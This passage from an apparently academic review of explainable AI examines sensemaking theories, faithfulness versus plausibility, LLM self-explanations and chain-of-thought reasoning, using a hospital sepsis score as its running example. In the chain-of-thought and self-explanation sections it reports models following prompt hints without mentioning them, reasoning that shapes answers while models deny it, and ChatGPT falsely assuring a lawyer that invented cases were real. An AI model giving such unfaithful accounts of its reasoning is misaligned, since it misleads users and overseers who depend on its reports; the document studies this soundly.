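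The three accounts differ on where sensemaking happens and how to judge an explanation. Weick places sensemaking largely between people, in what they say to one another and expect to have to defend. Klein places it mainly in an individual's mind, and Russell and colleagues place much of it on paper or on a screen. Russell and colleagues would judge an explanation by whether users reach an answer faster, or reach a better one for the same effort. A follower of Klein would judge it by whether it helps users notice that their frame no longer fits. Weick's theory supplies no comparable test, because it describes how people settle on an account, whether or not that account is correct.

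### Seven claims about explanations

*Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) applies Weick's theory to explanations of AI outputs. Its example is a doctor who uses a diagnostic model with all the usual explanation tools. One chart shows which inputs mattered most for this patient, another shows which matter in general, and the doctor can change the inputs to see how the output changes. Kaur and colleagues argue that the doctor still can't rely on the model safely, because nothing on the screen shows that the patient's other symptoms are fluctuating, that the training data included few similar patients, or that the nurses have noticed relevant symptoms in the visiting family. They conclude that current methods "will always fall short" because designers try to improve the explanation and pay too little attention to the person who interprets it.

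They then turn each of Weick's properties into a claim about explanations. The right-hand column applies these claims to the sepsis score.

| Property | Claim by Kaur and colleagues | Possible effect on a clinician who sees 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Given several explanations, people adopt those that support a positive view of themselves | A surgeon may prefer to blame the ward code than to suspect an infection from their own operation |
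| Social | The same explanation works differently in different social settings | A junior doctor who has to justify the decision to a consultant may look for different reasons from a nurse handing over to the night shift |
| Retrospective | Explanations hinder sensemaking if they arrive before people have thought about the output | Someone who sees the attributions at once may never form their own view of the patient |
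| Enactive | The order in which people see explanations affects what they understand | Someone who sees the ward code first may start by doubting the model, and someone who sees the blood pressure first may start by worrying about the patient |
| Ongoing | An interruption changes what people understand, depending on the emotion it causes | A clinician who leaves to help with a missed case of sepsis may return readier to believe the score |
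| Extracted cues | Highlighting different parts of an explanation leads to different understandings | Low blood pressure in bold type may draw attention away from the ward code |
| Plausibility over accuracy | People with a plausible explanation do not go looking for the accurate one | Fever and low blood pressure seem reason enough, so the clinician does not ask what else raised the score |

Kaur and colleagues illustrate these hypotheses with invented cases but did not test them. The apartment experiments offer some indirect support for the claim about timing. Seeing the model's weights made people worse at catching its mistakes, but not when everyone had first estimated the price on their own. No single experiment varied whether people estimated first, so something else may account for the difference.

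The doctor's case also doesn't support the word "always". A hospital could add a note to the explanation saying that the training data included few similar patients, which would supply one of the missing facts. But no developer can foresee what the nurses will notice this morning or guarantee how a tired doctor will read the note. Kaur and colleagues therefore have a good argument that an explanation alone cannot ensure reliable use. Only experiments can determine how much a better explanation would help.

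Kaur and colleagues draw their proposed remedies from organisations that rarely have accidents despite doing dangerous work, such as nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Staff there watch for small failures, resist simple explanations and defer to whoever knows the situation best, regardless of rank. In a hospital, the software could show the clinician earlier patients with similar inputs but a different diagnosis. It could list the inputs that mattered least as well as most, or flag cases where the model's prediction is uncertain. Each member of the care team could review the case alone before they discuss it, and anyone who overrode the score could record why. Most of these measures would slow people down and make them less certain. Kaur and colleagues intend this, because they think displays designed for effortless use encourage people to accept outputs without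 thinking.

### Explaining what surrounds the model

Ehsan and Riedl propose three alternatives to opening the model.

One way to help users make sense of outputs is social transparency, which means showing them who did what with earlier outputs, when and why. Ehsan and Riedl describe Aziz, a software salesman whose AI tool recommends a price for a client. The tool lists the main factors behind the price, including sales quotas, costs and what other clients paid. Aziz offers that price, and the client finds it too high and walks out. The list of factors may have been accurate, but Aziz would probably have acted differently if he had seen that more than 65% of his colleagues had rejected the tool's recommendation, or that a director had sold the product at a loss because of budget cuts during the pandemic. In an earlier study with people who used AI in sales, cybersecurity and healthcare,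 Ehsan, Riedl and colleagues found that such information helped users judge how far to trust the system and gave them grounds to contest its recommendations.

On the sepsis screen, a note might show that doctors overrode four of the last five high scores on this ward, giving fever after surgery as the reason in three cases. This would help the clinician interpret the 80%, and the hospital could provide it without access to the model. Its value depends on the colleagues' judgement. If they all dismissed the scores out of habit, the note would pass the habit on, so it should also show which of those patients turned out to have sepsis.

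Another option is to probe the model from outside. With a chatbot, software can split a question into smaller ones whose answers are easier for the user to check. Before relying on the paper's summary, for example, Nadeem could have had the chatbot list the authors, the conference and the framework's dimensions one by one. The authors' names are on the paper's first page, so he would have caught that error quickly and had reason to doubt the rest. Ehsan and Riedl report that such questions have improved people's ability to judge whether to trust an answer. The sepsis model allows a simpler probe. Without seeing any of the model's weights, a clinician can learn that the ward code affects the score by removing the code from the input and seeing the score fall from 80% to 62%.

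Ehsan and Riedl put a less reliable method, rationale generation, in the same category. A separate system learns to produce explanations in everyday language from a model's inputs and outputs, without access to the model's internal workings. They compare this to the way people put thoughts into words without knowing what their neurons are doing. The method can produce useful advice, but a generated rationale, unlike the change from 80% to 62%, is not an observation of the model's behaviour.

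Their remaining proposal is to show users the seams, the places where the developers' assumptions do not match the conditions of use. Ehsan and Riedl compare this to a map of the spots in a house where the Wi-Fi doesn't reach, which helps people even though it doesn't fix the coverage. To find the seams, a design team first imagines what could go wrong once the system is in use. The team then asks what it would have to do to cause that failure, and at which stage of development. Finally, it decides which seams to show users and which to hide. In a design exercise with 43 people who used AI at work, participants found that the method revealed a system's blind spots and gave users ideas about where to start investigating. The exercise did not measure whether people who see the seams make better decisions.

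For the sepsis model, a description of one seam might read, "The developers trained this model before Ward 6 became an orthopaedic ward." A clinician can use that sentence straight away, but whoever wrote it had to know that the model uses the ward code, which they could learn only by inspecting the model or testing it systematically. Outsiders can probe a closed model or collect colleagues' experiences with it, but they often need its developers' help to find the seams.

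Interviews with professionals suggest that users want this kind of information. For *Explainable AI: Roles and Stakeholders* (2023), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had developed or used AI or autonomous systems. They needed to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works, and they needed access to engineers and vendors they trusted. Some had to understand a system well enough to explain it to someone else. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they already had. The sample was a small group of experienced people with postgraduate degrees, so it shows little about what a patient or a high-school student would want.

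### Explanations built from users' own reasoning

Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, set out to write explanations in the terms users already think in. They tested their method, MIND-X, on fake product reviews. Explanations from software that detects fake reviews often highlight the words that most affected its decision. Naveed and colleagues expected this to be of little use to shoppers, because fake and genuine reviews contain much the same words.

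They first interviewed ten people, all with university degrees, who thought aloud as they judged real and fake reviews. The interviewees trusted short reviews in plain language, reviews that mentioned both good and bad points, and casual photographs. They distrusted long descriptions, contradictions, repeated recommendations to buy, and photographs that looked like studio shots. They also knew that these signs could mislead them. One had judged a fake review genuine because its English was so plain that it seemed nobody would have paid for it.

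Naveed and colleagues then wrote these signs into a prompt for ChatGPT 5.0. They told the chatbot to classify a review and give at least two or three reasons, each consisting of a cue, how people perceive it, and why it influenced the classification. In a second prompt, they told it to turn the result into a convincing and trustworthy explanation for a shopper in a hurry. One review was for a toy that the writer had supposedly bought both for a daughter's Christmas and for a son's birthday. The explanation listed this contradiction, along with generic praise and awkward grammar. The rival explanation was the text of the review with individual words highlighted. The highlighting showed attributions for a different classifier, calculated by tracing its output back through its layers.

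In the evaluation, 166 people recruited online compared the two kinds of explanation side by side for six reviews. They used a scale from −2, for "much better" word highlighting, to +2, for a "much better" written explanation. The averages were:

| Quality | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 1.33 |
| Understandability | 1.31 |
| Trust | 1.22 |
| Help with the decision | 1.20 |
| Persuasiveness | 1.04 |
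| Less mental effort | 0.83 |

Participants favored the written explanations over the highlighting by a wide margin on all six qualities. The statistical tests treated the 996 comparisons as independent although each participant made six, but the differences are so large that this is unlikely to change the result. Many participants found the highlighting arbitrary, and one asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant". Others thought the written explanations were too long, and several wanted highlighting and written explanations together.

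Most of the six ratings probably recorded a single overall impression, since satisfaction correlated with understandability at 0.99 and trust with help with the decision at 0.96. Only mental effort was clearly distinct. The two sets of explanations also differed in format, length and content and came from different classifiers. People strongly preferred one set, but the comparison does not show that they did so because its explanations matched their own reasoning. To test that, Naveed and colleagues would have needed a third set, written by ChatGPT without any material from the interviews.

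The study also did not measure what people did with the explanations. Participants rated "help with the decision" themselves, and nobody counted how many reviews they judged correctly. ChatGPT had classified all the reviews correctly, so a participant who believed every explanation would have judged every review correctly. The same prompt might well have produced an equally convincing explanation for a wrong classification, using the signs that people already associate with fakes. Naveed and colleagues did not measure faithfulness either. They consider it neither necessary nor sufficient for sensemaking, though they also describe a dilemma between explanations that match the model and explanations that people can use.

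### Explanation as a conversation

The explanations in the MIND-X study were finished texts, and participants could not ask about anything they did not understand. Mathur and Desai (2026) argue in *Explanations as Dialogues* that this is the wrong way to study explanations now that so many people use AI through conversation. They propose that researchers treat the whole exchange as the explanation, including follow-up questions, misunderstandings and attempts to clear them up. In a 2025 study of older adults, Mathur and other colleagues had already described explanations as conversational exchanges that should not come to a dead end.

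Mathur and Desai make their case with imagined scenes based on earlier research. Margaret is 72 and uses an app to manage her medication. The app detects a worrying pattern and suggests that she discuss it with her doctor. When she asks what she said to cause concern, it replies that she reported fatigue on five of the last seven days, that her blood pressure averaged 142/91, and that her adherence score is 61%. She reads this twice, puts the phone away and never mentions it to her doctor. In another scene, a student called Kimi gets the same type of algebra problem wrong three times and receives the same correct explanation each time. A human tutor would have asked what she thought had gone wrong and discovered that she was misreading which term to isolate first.

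MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands already allowed a limited kind of conversation, but a language model can also rephrase an answer or respond to a new question. This reduces what Russell and colleagues call the cost of finding the data one needs. A clinician could ask what has changed since yesterday, why the patient in the next bed has a lower score, and whether a recent operation could account for the fever, without searching through three screens.

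In a third scene, David asks a travel assistant why it recommended a destination, and it replies that he had mentioned travelling with a child and liking the outdoors. The reply satisfies him, but neither he nor anyone else can tell from it whether those remarks affected the recommendation or whether the assistant put them together afterwards as a justification. Mathur and Desai worry that a fluent answer that refers to the user's own words may encourage too much trust. They offer a research programme, not a tested design, and leave open how such a system should show uncertainty without spoiling the conversation.

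Part of the problem has a technical solution when the model being explained is separate from the chatbot. If a clinician asks what the score would be without the ward code, the software can rerun the sepsis formula without it and have the chatbot report the result, 62%, which is a fact about the model. If the chatbot instead composes a reply from general information about sepsis, the reply may be medically sound and still misdescribe the score. Clinicians would need some way to tell which kind of answer they were reading.

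### The argument for the sensemaking view

These writers differ in their methods but share most of an argument, which runs as follows:

1. Users want an explanation because they have to decide what to do with an output.
2. To decide, they must fit the output into an account of their situation.
3. Much of what that account requires is outside the model, and users can do little with much of what is inside it.
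4. An explanation is good to the extent that it serves the purpose for which its recipient needs it.
5. Therefore, a good explanation for users is one that helps them interpret the output in their situation, and disclosing the model's internal workings is neither sufficient for this nor always necessary.

The argument covers only users. By its own standard, an explanation for developers, auditors or affected people may have to disclose how the model works, so the argument does not refute the view that people inspecting a model need disclosure.

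Even for users, the claim that the relevant information lies outside the model is only partly true. The nurses' observations, the patient's breakfast and the risk of waiting an hour are outside it. But the ward code is inside it, and a clinician who does not know about it may misinterpret the score. So the argument gives stronger support to the conclusion that disclosure is not sufficient than to the conclusion that users don't need it. Whether they need it depends on whether the model has done something they would not expect.

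People do not try to make sense of every output. Sieck and colleagues observe that an anomaly or uncertainty usually prompts them to try. A clinician who sees 80% beside the name of a patient who is obviously very ill may simply start treatment. This fits what Hoffman and colleagues heard from the professionals, only about half of whom always wanted explanations or needed better ones. It suggests that an explanation is most valuable when an output conflicts with something the user knows. But a wrong output that matches the user's expectations gives them no reason to look for an explanation.

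### Understanding or comfort

The most serious objection is that an explanation could count as helping someone interpret an output when it merely reassures them. Suppose two clinicians see the same score for the same patient. One reads a well-written paragraph about how infection causes fever and low blood pressure. The other learns that the ward code added 18 percentage points to the score and that the ward has since changed its purpose. The first clinician may well feel that they understand the score better, but only the second has learned something that could show it to be too high. If sensemaking ends when a person has an account that seems good enough to act on, then both clinicians have made sense of the output.

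The MIND-X study illustrates the risk, since its questionnaire counted persuasiveness as a strength and did not check whether participants should have been persuaded. Naveed and colleagues warn that measures based only on what people prefer could reward "fluent but unfounded stories". They want researchers to test whether an explanation is consistent with the model, and whether users can work out why the evidence supports the output and contest the output when it does not. The paragraph about infection might fail the first test because it leaves out the ward code. These tests address the risk, but they bring back much of what the disclosure view required, since someone must find out how the model behaves before approving the explanation.

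Ehsan and Riedl could reply that reassurance alone fails their test of actionability because it gives no one a new option. The clinician who knows about the ward code can check the score without the code, ask the developers about it or give the score less weight. The other clinician can only accept the score with more confidence. But some explanations are both actionable and false. If a chatbot wrongly attributed the score to lactate, the clinician could order another lactate test, but the test would reveal nothing about the ward.

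A better reply draws on Klein's account, in which sensemaking involves questioning a frame as much as building one. By that standard, an explanation that makes every output seem reasonable is a bad one, because it helps users preserve a frame they should be questioning. Kaur and colleagues' proposals follow the same logic, since a clinician who sees a similar patient with a different diagnosis will probably become less comfortable. Satisfaction therefore need not count as a sign of success under the sensemaking view. Some other sign is needed, and the obvious one is how people respond when the output is wrong. The MIND-X study could not test this because it included no wrong outputs.

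Defenders of the view can add that disclosure may comfort people too. The weights shown in the apartment experiments were perfectly faithful to the model, yet seeing them did not help people catch its errors. Naveed and colleagues call this kind of effect a "gloss of transparency", where a display looks informative but does not help anyone judge the output. A faithful description does not mislead users about the model, but they may still miss what it implies.

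## When an explanation makes sense but does not match the model

Suppose the hospital's software prints the same sentence beside two patients' sepsis scores: "Fever and low blood pressure raised this patient's risk." The first patient is on a general ward and has a score of 62%. The sentence is faithful because no other input raised the score. The second patient is on the ward whose code the model uses and has a score of 80%. The sentence leaves out the ward code, which added 18 percentage points. The sentence is equally plausible in both cases, so a clinician cannot tell from reading it which score it describes correctly.

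Plausibility can also vary while faithfulness stays the same. A complete account of the 80% score includes the ward code. A clinician who thinks the ward takes patients after major surgery may find this reasonable, while a colleague who knows that the ward has changed its purpose may find it absurd. Since faithfulness depends on the model and plausibility on the reader, all four combinations are possible:

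| | Plausible to the clinician | Implausible to the clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the model | "Fever and low blood pressure raised the score to 62%", for a patient on a general ward | "Fever, low blood pressure and the ward code raised the score to 80%", read by someone who knows that the ward has changed |
| Unfaithful to the model | "Fever and low blood pressure raised the score to 80%", for a patient whose score also depends on the ward code | "The patient's blood group raised the score to 80%", although the model has no such input |

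Someone who judges explanations only by how plausible they sound will reject a true account of a badly designed model and accept a false one that sounds plausible. The sentence about blood group does little harm because it gives readers a reason to ask questions, which the fluent account that leaves out the ward code does not.

Researchers can measure separately whether an explanation makes sense to people and whether it matches the model. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests language models that explain a prediction by proposing a small edit to the text that would change it. The edit counts as faithful if the model's prediction does change on the edited text. A separate score measures how much the edit overlaps with the evidence that human annotators marked in the original.

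### The dilemma and a two-part standard

In the MIND-X experiment, shoppers preferred written reasons to highlighted words. Naveed and colleagues see this result as a sign of a wider dilemma. Some explanations have a demonstrable link to the model's calculations but seem opaque or arbitrary to users, while others are clear and useful but have no confirmed link to the model and may contain invented details. They think improving an explanation in one respect will not make up for a failure in the other, because people expect explanations both to reflect the system accurately and to suit the situation in which they have to judge and act.

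Naveed and colleagues found signs of this in participants' comments. One participant wrote that an explanation "shows whether the review is good", as if it were about the review, while others wanted to know how the AI had reached its decision. Many conflated the two. The researchers therefore propose judging an explanation by its model-fit and world-fit. Model-fit is whether the explanation makes the system's decision procedure understandable and checkable. World-fit is whether it connects the decision to evidence that people can recognise and assess. They would make developers responsible for backing up claims about the model, interface designers for making explanations understandable, and evaluators for testing both qualities together.

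The comments are weaker support for this standard than Naveed and colleagues suggest. Martens and colleagues had warned against confusing a question about a system with a question about the world, and participants who combined the two may simply have been confused. A review can contradict itself even if the classifier didn't use the contradiction. The standard is most useful if evaluators score an explanation's fit with the world separately from its fit with the model, so that a high score on the first can't hide a low score on the second.

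The standard gives sensible results for the 80% score. The fluent account has good world-fit, since the clinician can check the fever and the blood pressure at the bedside, but poor model-fit. A bare list of weights has good model-fit but poor world-fit. "The ward code added 18 points, and the ward no longer takes the patients it took when the developers trained the model" does well on both. So the dilemma can be avoided, though this is hardest when nobody can establish what the model did. That is usually the case with large language models, which also write the most fluent explanations.

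### When a chatbot explains itself

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a chatbot's explanation of its own answer does not explain that answer. If a user asks why the model gave an answer, the model runs again and generates more text. A true explanation of the earlier run would have to draw on the training data, weights or activations behind it. Sarkar reasons that if the model has no access to this information while it writes the explanation, the explanation cannot reflect it. Asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt may improve the answer, but the explanation still has no basis in the computation. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they stand outside the process they appear to describe.

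Sarkar illustrates the danger with the example of New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had tried to check a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real. ChatGPT replied that it was, and that he could find it in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis. The reply looked like a check on the earlier answer but was only another output of the same kind.

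Sarkar shows that a self-explanation is not a readout of the model's computation, but the explanation could still carry information about the model. The same weights produce both the answer and the explanation, so a tendency that affects one may also affect the other. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran such an experiment on 18 language models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. In one task, a model read a short description of a patient, judged whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its judgement. The researchers then picked a similar patient from the same dataset, who differed in at most two features. Five other language models predicted what the original model would answer for the second patient, once without its explanation and once with it. If the explanation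 reveals how the model decides, it should improve these predictions. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Over 7,000 pairs of questions on health, business and ethics, the 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%. Gains also varied widely by subject, from 6% for moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes.

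Mayne and colleagues also replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. For the Claude models, the gain was 30.2% with their own explanations and 28.0% with the substitutes. The difference was largest for the GPT-5 models, at 35.9% against 31.7%. Self-explanations had a small advantage in all five families, which counts against the view that they cannot reflect anything particular to the model giving them. But most of the gain remained when the explanation came from another model. A sensible argument about heart disease helps an observer predict what any competent model will answer, whether or not it describes how the model reached its answer.

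Some explanations were worse than none. Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of them led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women. Its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, although a reader who believed the stated principle would have predicted that the car would stay on course. Mayne and colleagues stress that their measure is an average, which offers little assurance to someone who must rely on a single explanation.

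People seem to gain less from self-explanations than language models do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. The volunteers knew how GPT-4 had answered a related question, and in a second phase they also saw its explanation. Seeing the explanation raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question, but sometimes they misled people. One volunteer read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs, and wrongly concluded that GPT-4 would judge police officers to be in danger. The sample was small and GPT-4 is an old model, but confidence rose far more than the gain in accuracy justified.

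Sarkar would keep these texts but use them differently. A user who asks for an explanation would first see a notice that the model cannot explain its own behaviour, followed by arguments for and against its answer. For the patient with the 80% score, the argument for sepsis might be that fever and low blood pressure are signs of infection, and the argument against might be that fever is common after an operation and the patient is eating breakfast. The clinician can check these statements without knowing anything about the model. The text can therefore be correct about the evidence for and against sepsis in this patient, though it cannot establish what produced the score. Sarkar cites studies in which guiding questions improved reading comprehension and explanations phrased as questions improved people's logical judgement. These studies make the proposal reasonable, but they did not test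 the notice.

### Reasoning written before the answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning is more plausibly faithful than an explanation written afterwards, because the model generates each piece of text from everything before it, so the reasoning can help cause the answer.

A model's written reasoning may not be what leads to its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two routes by which a prompt can affect an answer. Information can pass from the prompt into the reasoning and from there into the answer, in which case the reasoning is faithful. Or it can pass directly from the prompt to the answer, in which case the reasoning has no effect. Because the direct route is possible even when the reasoning contains enough information to support the answer, researchers must also show that the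 model uses the reasoning.

Earlier experiments tested for the shortcut by adding a hint to the prompt, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. Models often followed the hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. Mayne and colleagues point out that newer models follow such hints less often, so the test reveals less about them. According to the review of earlier work in *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as on the model.

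Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, looked at individual steps. They define the importance of a step as the change it makes to the probability of the final answer:

importance = P(answer | text up to and including the step) − P(answer | text before the step)

Researchers estimated the probability that the model would arrive at the same answer from a given point by having it continue from there 50 times and counting how often it did. In a geometry problem, a model wrote two similar-looking passages questioning whether it had made a mistake. The probability did not change after the passage that questioned the problem setup. The other passage questioned the coordinates of one point and found a wrong sign, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%.

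Du and colleagues then asked language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best performance possible given the noise in the measurements. A model trained for this task came close to that limit when the final answer was wrong, but recovered only a small part of the available information when the answer was right. The text therefore contains some, but not all, of the information about which steps mattered.

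Du and colleagues also found that larger models, and models in a "thinking" mode that writes longer reasoning, improved mainly because they were already likely to succeed at the first step. In one small model, switching on thinking raised the share of responses that stayed on course throughout from 24% to 61%. The researchers go too far in concluding that these problems were effectively solved before the response began, because every continuation they sampled wrote out further reasoning before it reached an answer. A high probability of success at the start shows that the model reliably reaches the answer when it writes out this reasoning, but doesn't show that it could do so without it.

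Human readers also find it hard to judge the role of individual steps in a model's reasoning. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg deleted sentences one at a time from two models' reasoning on school arithmetic problems and recorded which deletions changed a later sentence. They then showed 80 university graduates a later sentence and four earlier ones, and asked which deletion had changed it. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Even on the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same sentence, that choice was correct only 40% of the time.

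One problem concerned a runner doing 60-metre sprints. The later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters". A reader would trace it to the earlier sentence that gives the distance, but the sentence whose deletion changed it was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The distance may still have played a part, because the question also gives it and the model could use it from there after the earlier sentence was deleted. The test identifies sentences the model needed, and there may be few of these in easy problems with much repetition. Levy and colleagues thus provide good evidence that readers cannot reconstruct how a model used each sentence, but weaker evidence that readers misjudge which information it used.

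Asking a model about its reasoning does not establish whether its explanation is faithful either. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that written reasoning influences answers, but that models' replies do not acknowledge this influence when someone asks about it. Comparing the text with the model's internal workings is more promising. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) tracks how the content of the activations changes across layers as the reasoning proceeds, on the hypothesis that faithful and unfaithful reasoning leave different traces. This requires access to the activations, which users of closed models do not have.

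For some purposes, the reader doesn't need to know whether an explanation matches the model. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates the question of whether written reasoning represents the model's computation from the question of whether the reasoning is valid. Someone who checks every step of a mathematical proof can accept the theorem even if the model found it in another way. An 80% risk score can't be checked like this, because no chain of valid steps leads from a fever and low blood pressure to exactly that number, and the score's meaning depends on the model that produced it.

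### Explanations as idealisations

Philosophers have defended imperfect explanations on more general grounds, focusing mainly on post-hoc methods such as LIME. Critics call these explanations rationalisations because LIME's linear model works differently from the black box and sometimes gives different predictions. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts both points but argues that the explanations can still provide understanding, since scientists learn from models with the same faults.

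The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its amount n and temperature T, where R is a constant. It treats molecules as if they took up almost no space and did not attract one another. No such molecules exist, but someone who knows the law can understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside. The law is simple enough to use, and its omission of the forces between molecules indicates that those forces make little difference under ordinary conditions.

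Idealisations can even leave out factors that matter, to highlight one cause among many. Biologists have used a model with an infinite population and asexual reproduction to explain why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours. These assumptions remove chance effects that would obscure the long-term benefit of sharing.

Fleisher argues that LIME's linear models serve the same purposes. In one well-known case, LIME revealed that a classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A linear model does not accurately describe how a neural network calculates, but this one correctly identified what the classifier depended on. Explanations of this kind can accurately show which small changes to an input would alter the output, but not how the network combines its inputs or what it would do with a very different case.

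The defence works only if the omitted factors make little difference to the question being asked. Suppose the sepsis model had a fourth input, admission at a weekend, with a weight of 0.02. An explanation that ignored it would misstate an 80% risk by about 0.3 percentage points, and few clinicians would mind. Leaving out the ward code misstates the risk by 18 points and falsely suggests that the ward is irrelevant. Physicists also know when the gas law breaks down. A chatbot's paragraph about fever and blood pressure comes with no such conditions, and nobody has fitted it to the model's behaviour. Fleisher's argument can justify a well-tested LIME explanation, but not a paragraph that only sounds right.

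Fleisher concedes that a bank owes a rejected applicant a true reason, so if it says their income was too low, income must actually have driven the decision. He also concedes that existing explanation methods often disagree about the same output. He claims that nothing rules out understanding through such methods in principle, but allows that successful uses may be rare.

### Approximations in science

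Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, makes a similar case for scientific research, where the model is usually a means of learning about nature. Oh distinguishes the natural phenomenon, the function a model learned from data about it, and the simpler approximation provided by a post-hoc method. Suppose the attributions for a diagnostic model point to a particular protein. Even if they misrepresent the model, a laboratory can test whether the protein plays a role in the disease. Oh asks only for "bounded factivity", meaning truth within openly stated limits, and wants researchers to check the results by experiment.

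Such an explanation can therefore be wrong about the model and still lead to a true answer about the disease. The experiment makes this safe because it can expose a false lead. A clinician who has to act within the hour has no such check, and a false explanation of the score could lead them to look for the wrong thing.

Oh also compares post-hoc methods to human experts, whose stated reasons often don't match what they attended to. People rely on experts anyway because of their record. But a good record justifies confidence in an expert's judgements, not in their account of how they reached them. Similarly, a sepsis model with a good record deserves some trust even if nobody explains it, but that record doesn't support any particular explanation. Oh's defence of post-hoc methods also excludes generative models, such as those behind chatbots, and methods that do no better than random attribution,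 a fault earlier research had found in many popular methods.

### Useful instead of accurate

Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, draws on Weick's theory of sensemaking. In Li's reading, the value of an interpretation depends on both how well it matches reality and how well it guides action, and explainable AI has focused too much on matching reality.

Li generated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula, trained several kinds of model on them, and explained each model with SHAP to show how hard it is to find the one correct explanation. All the models had low error, but their explanations differed. Under the formula, the length of a person's credit history shifts the score by 31.25 points on average, but SHAP gave 27.7 points for one model and 35.4 for another. Li proposes collecting a set of explanations that work about equally well. One language model writes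 explanations of the patterns in the data, another uses them to make predictions, and a third revises the instructions based on the errors. In tests, this system predicted customer cancellations, patient survival and clicks on a streaming platform better than the rival methods.

These results support a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. Li defines faithfulness as fit to the relationships in the data, whereas the disclosure view requires fit to the model. Two models that have learned slightly different things should receive different attributions, so the credit experiment does not show that SHAP described either model wrongly. "Useful" also has a special sense here, since the explanations helped a language model make predictions, while Weick wrote about people who have to act. A hospital could use Li's explanations to learn which patterns in its records help to predict sepsis, but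 a clinician could not use them to learn why the hospital's existing model gave this patient 80%.

One of Li's own theorems shows the risk of settling for usefulness. Suppose an explanation predicts almost as well as the true pattern overall, with a difference in error of at most ε, but does worse by an average of δ on some group of cases. If the mix of cases then shifts so that a fraction λ of them comes from an extra supply of that group, the explanation's excess error is at least

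λδ − ε

With δ = 0.5, ε = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, that is 0.04, four times the original difference. The same arithmetic applies when the comparison is with the hospital's model instead of the true pattern. An account that mentions only fever and low blood pressure may describe the scores well enough while few patients come from the ward with the code. If the hospital starts sending more patients there, the account will become less accurate even though its wording stays the same.

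## Correct use, and the argument that sensemaking secures it

An explanation of a sepsis score is worth having if it leads clinicians to treat the right patients. Many people expect clinicians to do this once they have made sense of the score. Whether they do depends on what counts as using a score correctly, and on whether several assumptions about what people do with explanations are true.

### What counts as correct use

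Researchers usually equate correct use with appropriate reliance, which means following a system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) stress in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that reliance is a behavior, whereas trust is an attitude. Someone may distrust a bank adviser but still decide that following the advice is their best option, or trust the adviser in general but reject one recommendation. A questionnaire about trust therefore cannot show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

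"Correct use" can also have a wider meaning. If a hospital developed its sepsis model for adults, applying it to newborns would be misuse even when the score was right. Using the score to decide who should leave intensive care would also be misuse, because the model was not built for that decision. A clinician may also have a duty to examine the patient before acting on any score. Regulators and hospital managers have to consider these issues, but none of them depends on whether a particular output is correct.

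The narrower definition is also limited, because it assumes that advice is either right or wrong. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. Appropriate reliance is therefore easier to define for a diagnosis than for a chatbot's opinion on whether to change jobs.

### A hundred yes-or-no cases

Measuring appropriate reliance requires two rates: how often a user adopts right advice and how often they override wrong advice. Suppose a system answers yes or no in 100 cases and is right in 75. Because there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one gives the right one. A user who adopts 60 of the 75 right answers and overrides 10 of the 25 wrong ones makes 70 correct decisions. The table shows how different explanations might change these results.

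| | Right answers adopted (of 75) | Wrong answers overridden (of 25) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60 (80%) | 10 (40%) | 70 |
| Explanation that persuades the user of more right answers | 68 (91%) | 10 (40%) | 78 |
| Explanation that exposes more wrong answers | 60 (80%) | 18 (72%) | 78 |
| Explanation that makes the user readier to accept any answer | 69 (92%) | 5 (20%) | 74 |
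| User accepts every answer | 75 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 75 |

Two of the explanations raise the score to 78. With one, the user still accepts the same 15 wrong answers but rejects fewer right ones, so they have become somewhat better at telling the two apart. With the other, they catch eight more wrong answers. A hospital that keeps a clinician involved to catch the model's mistakes would care a great deal about this difference, which the score doesn't show.

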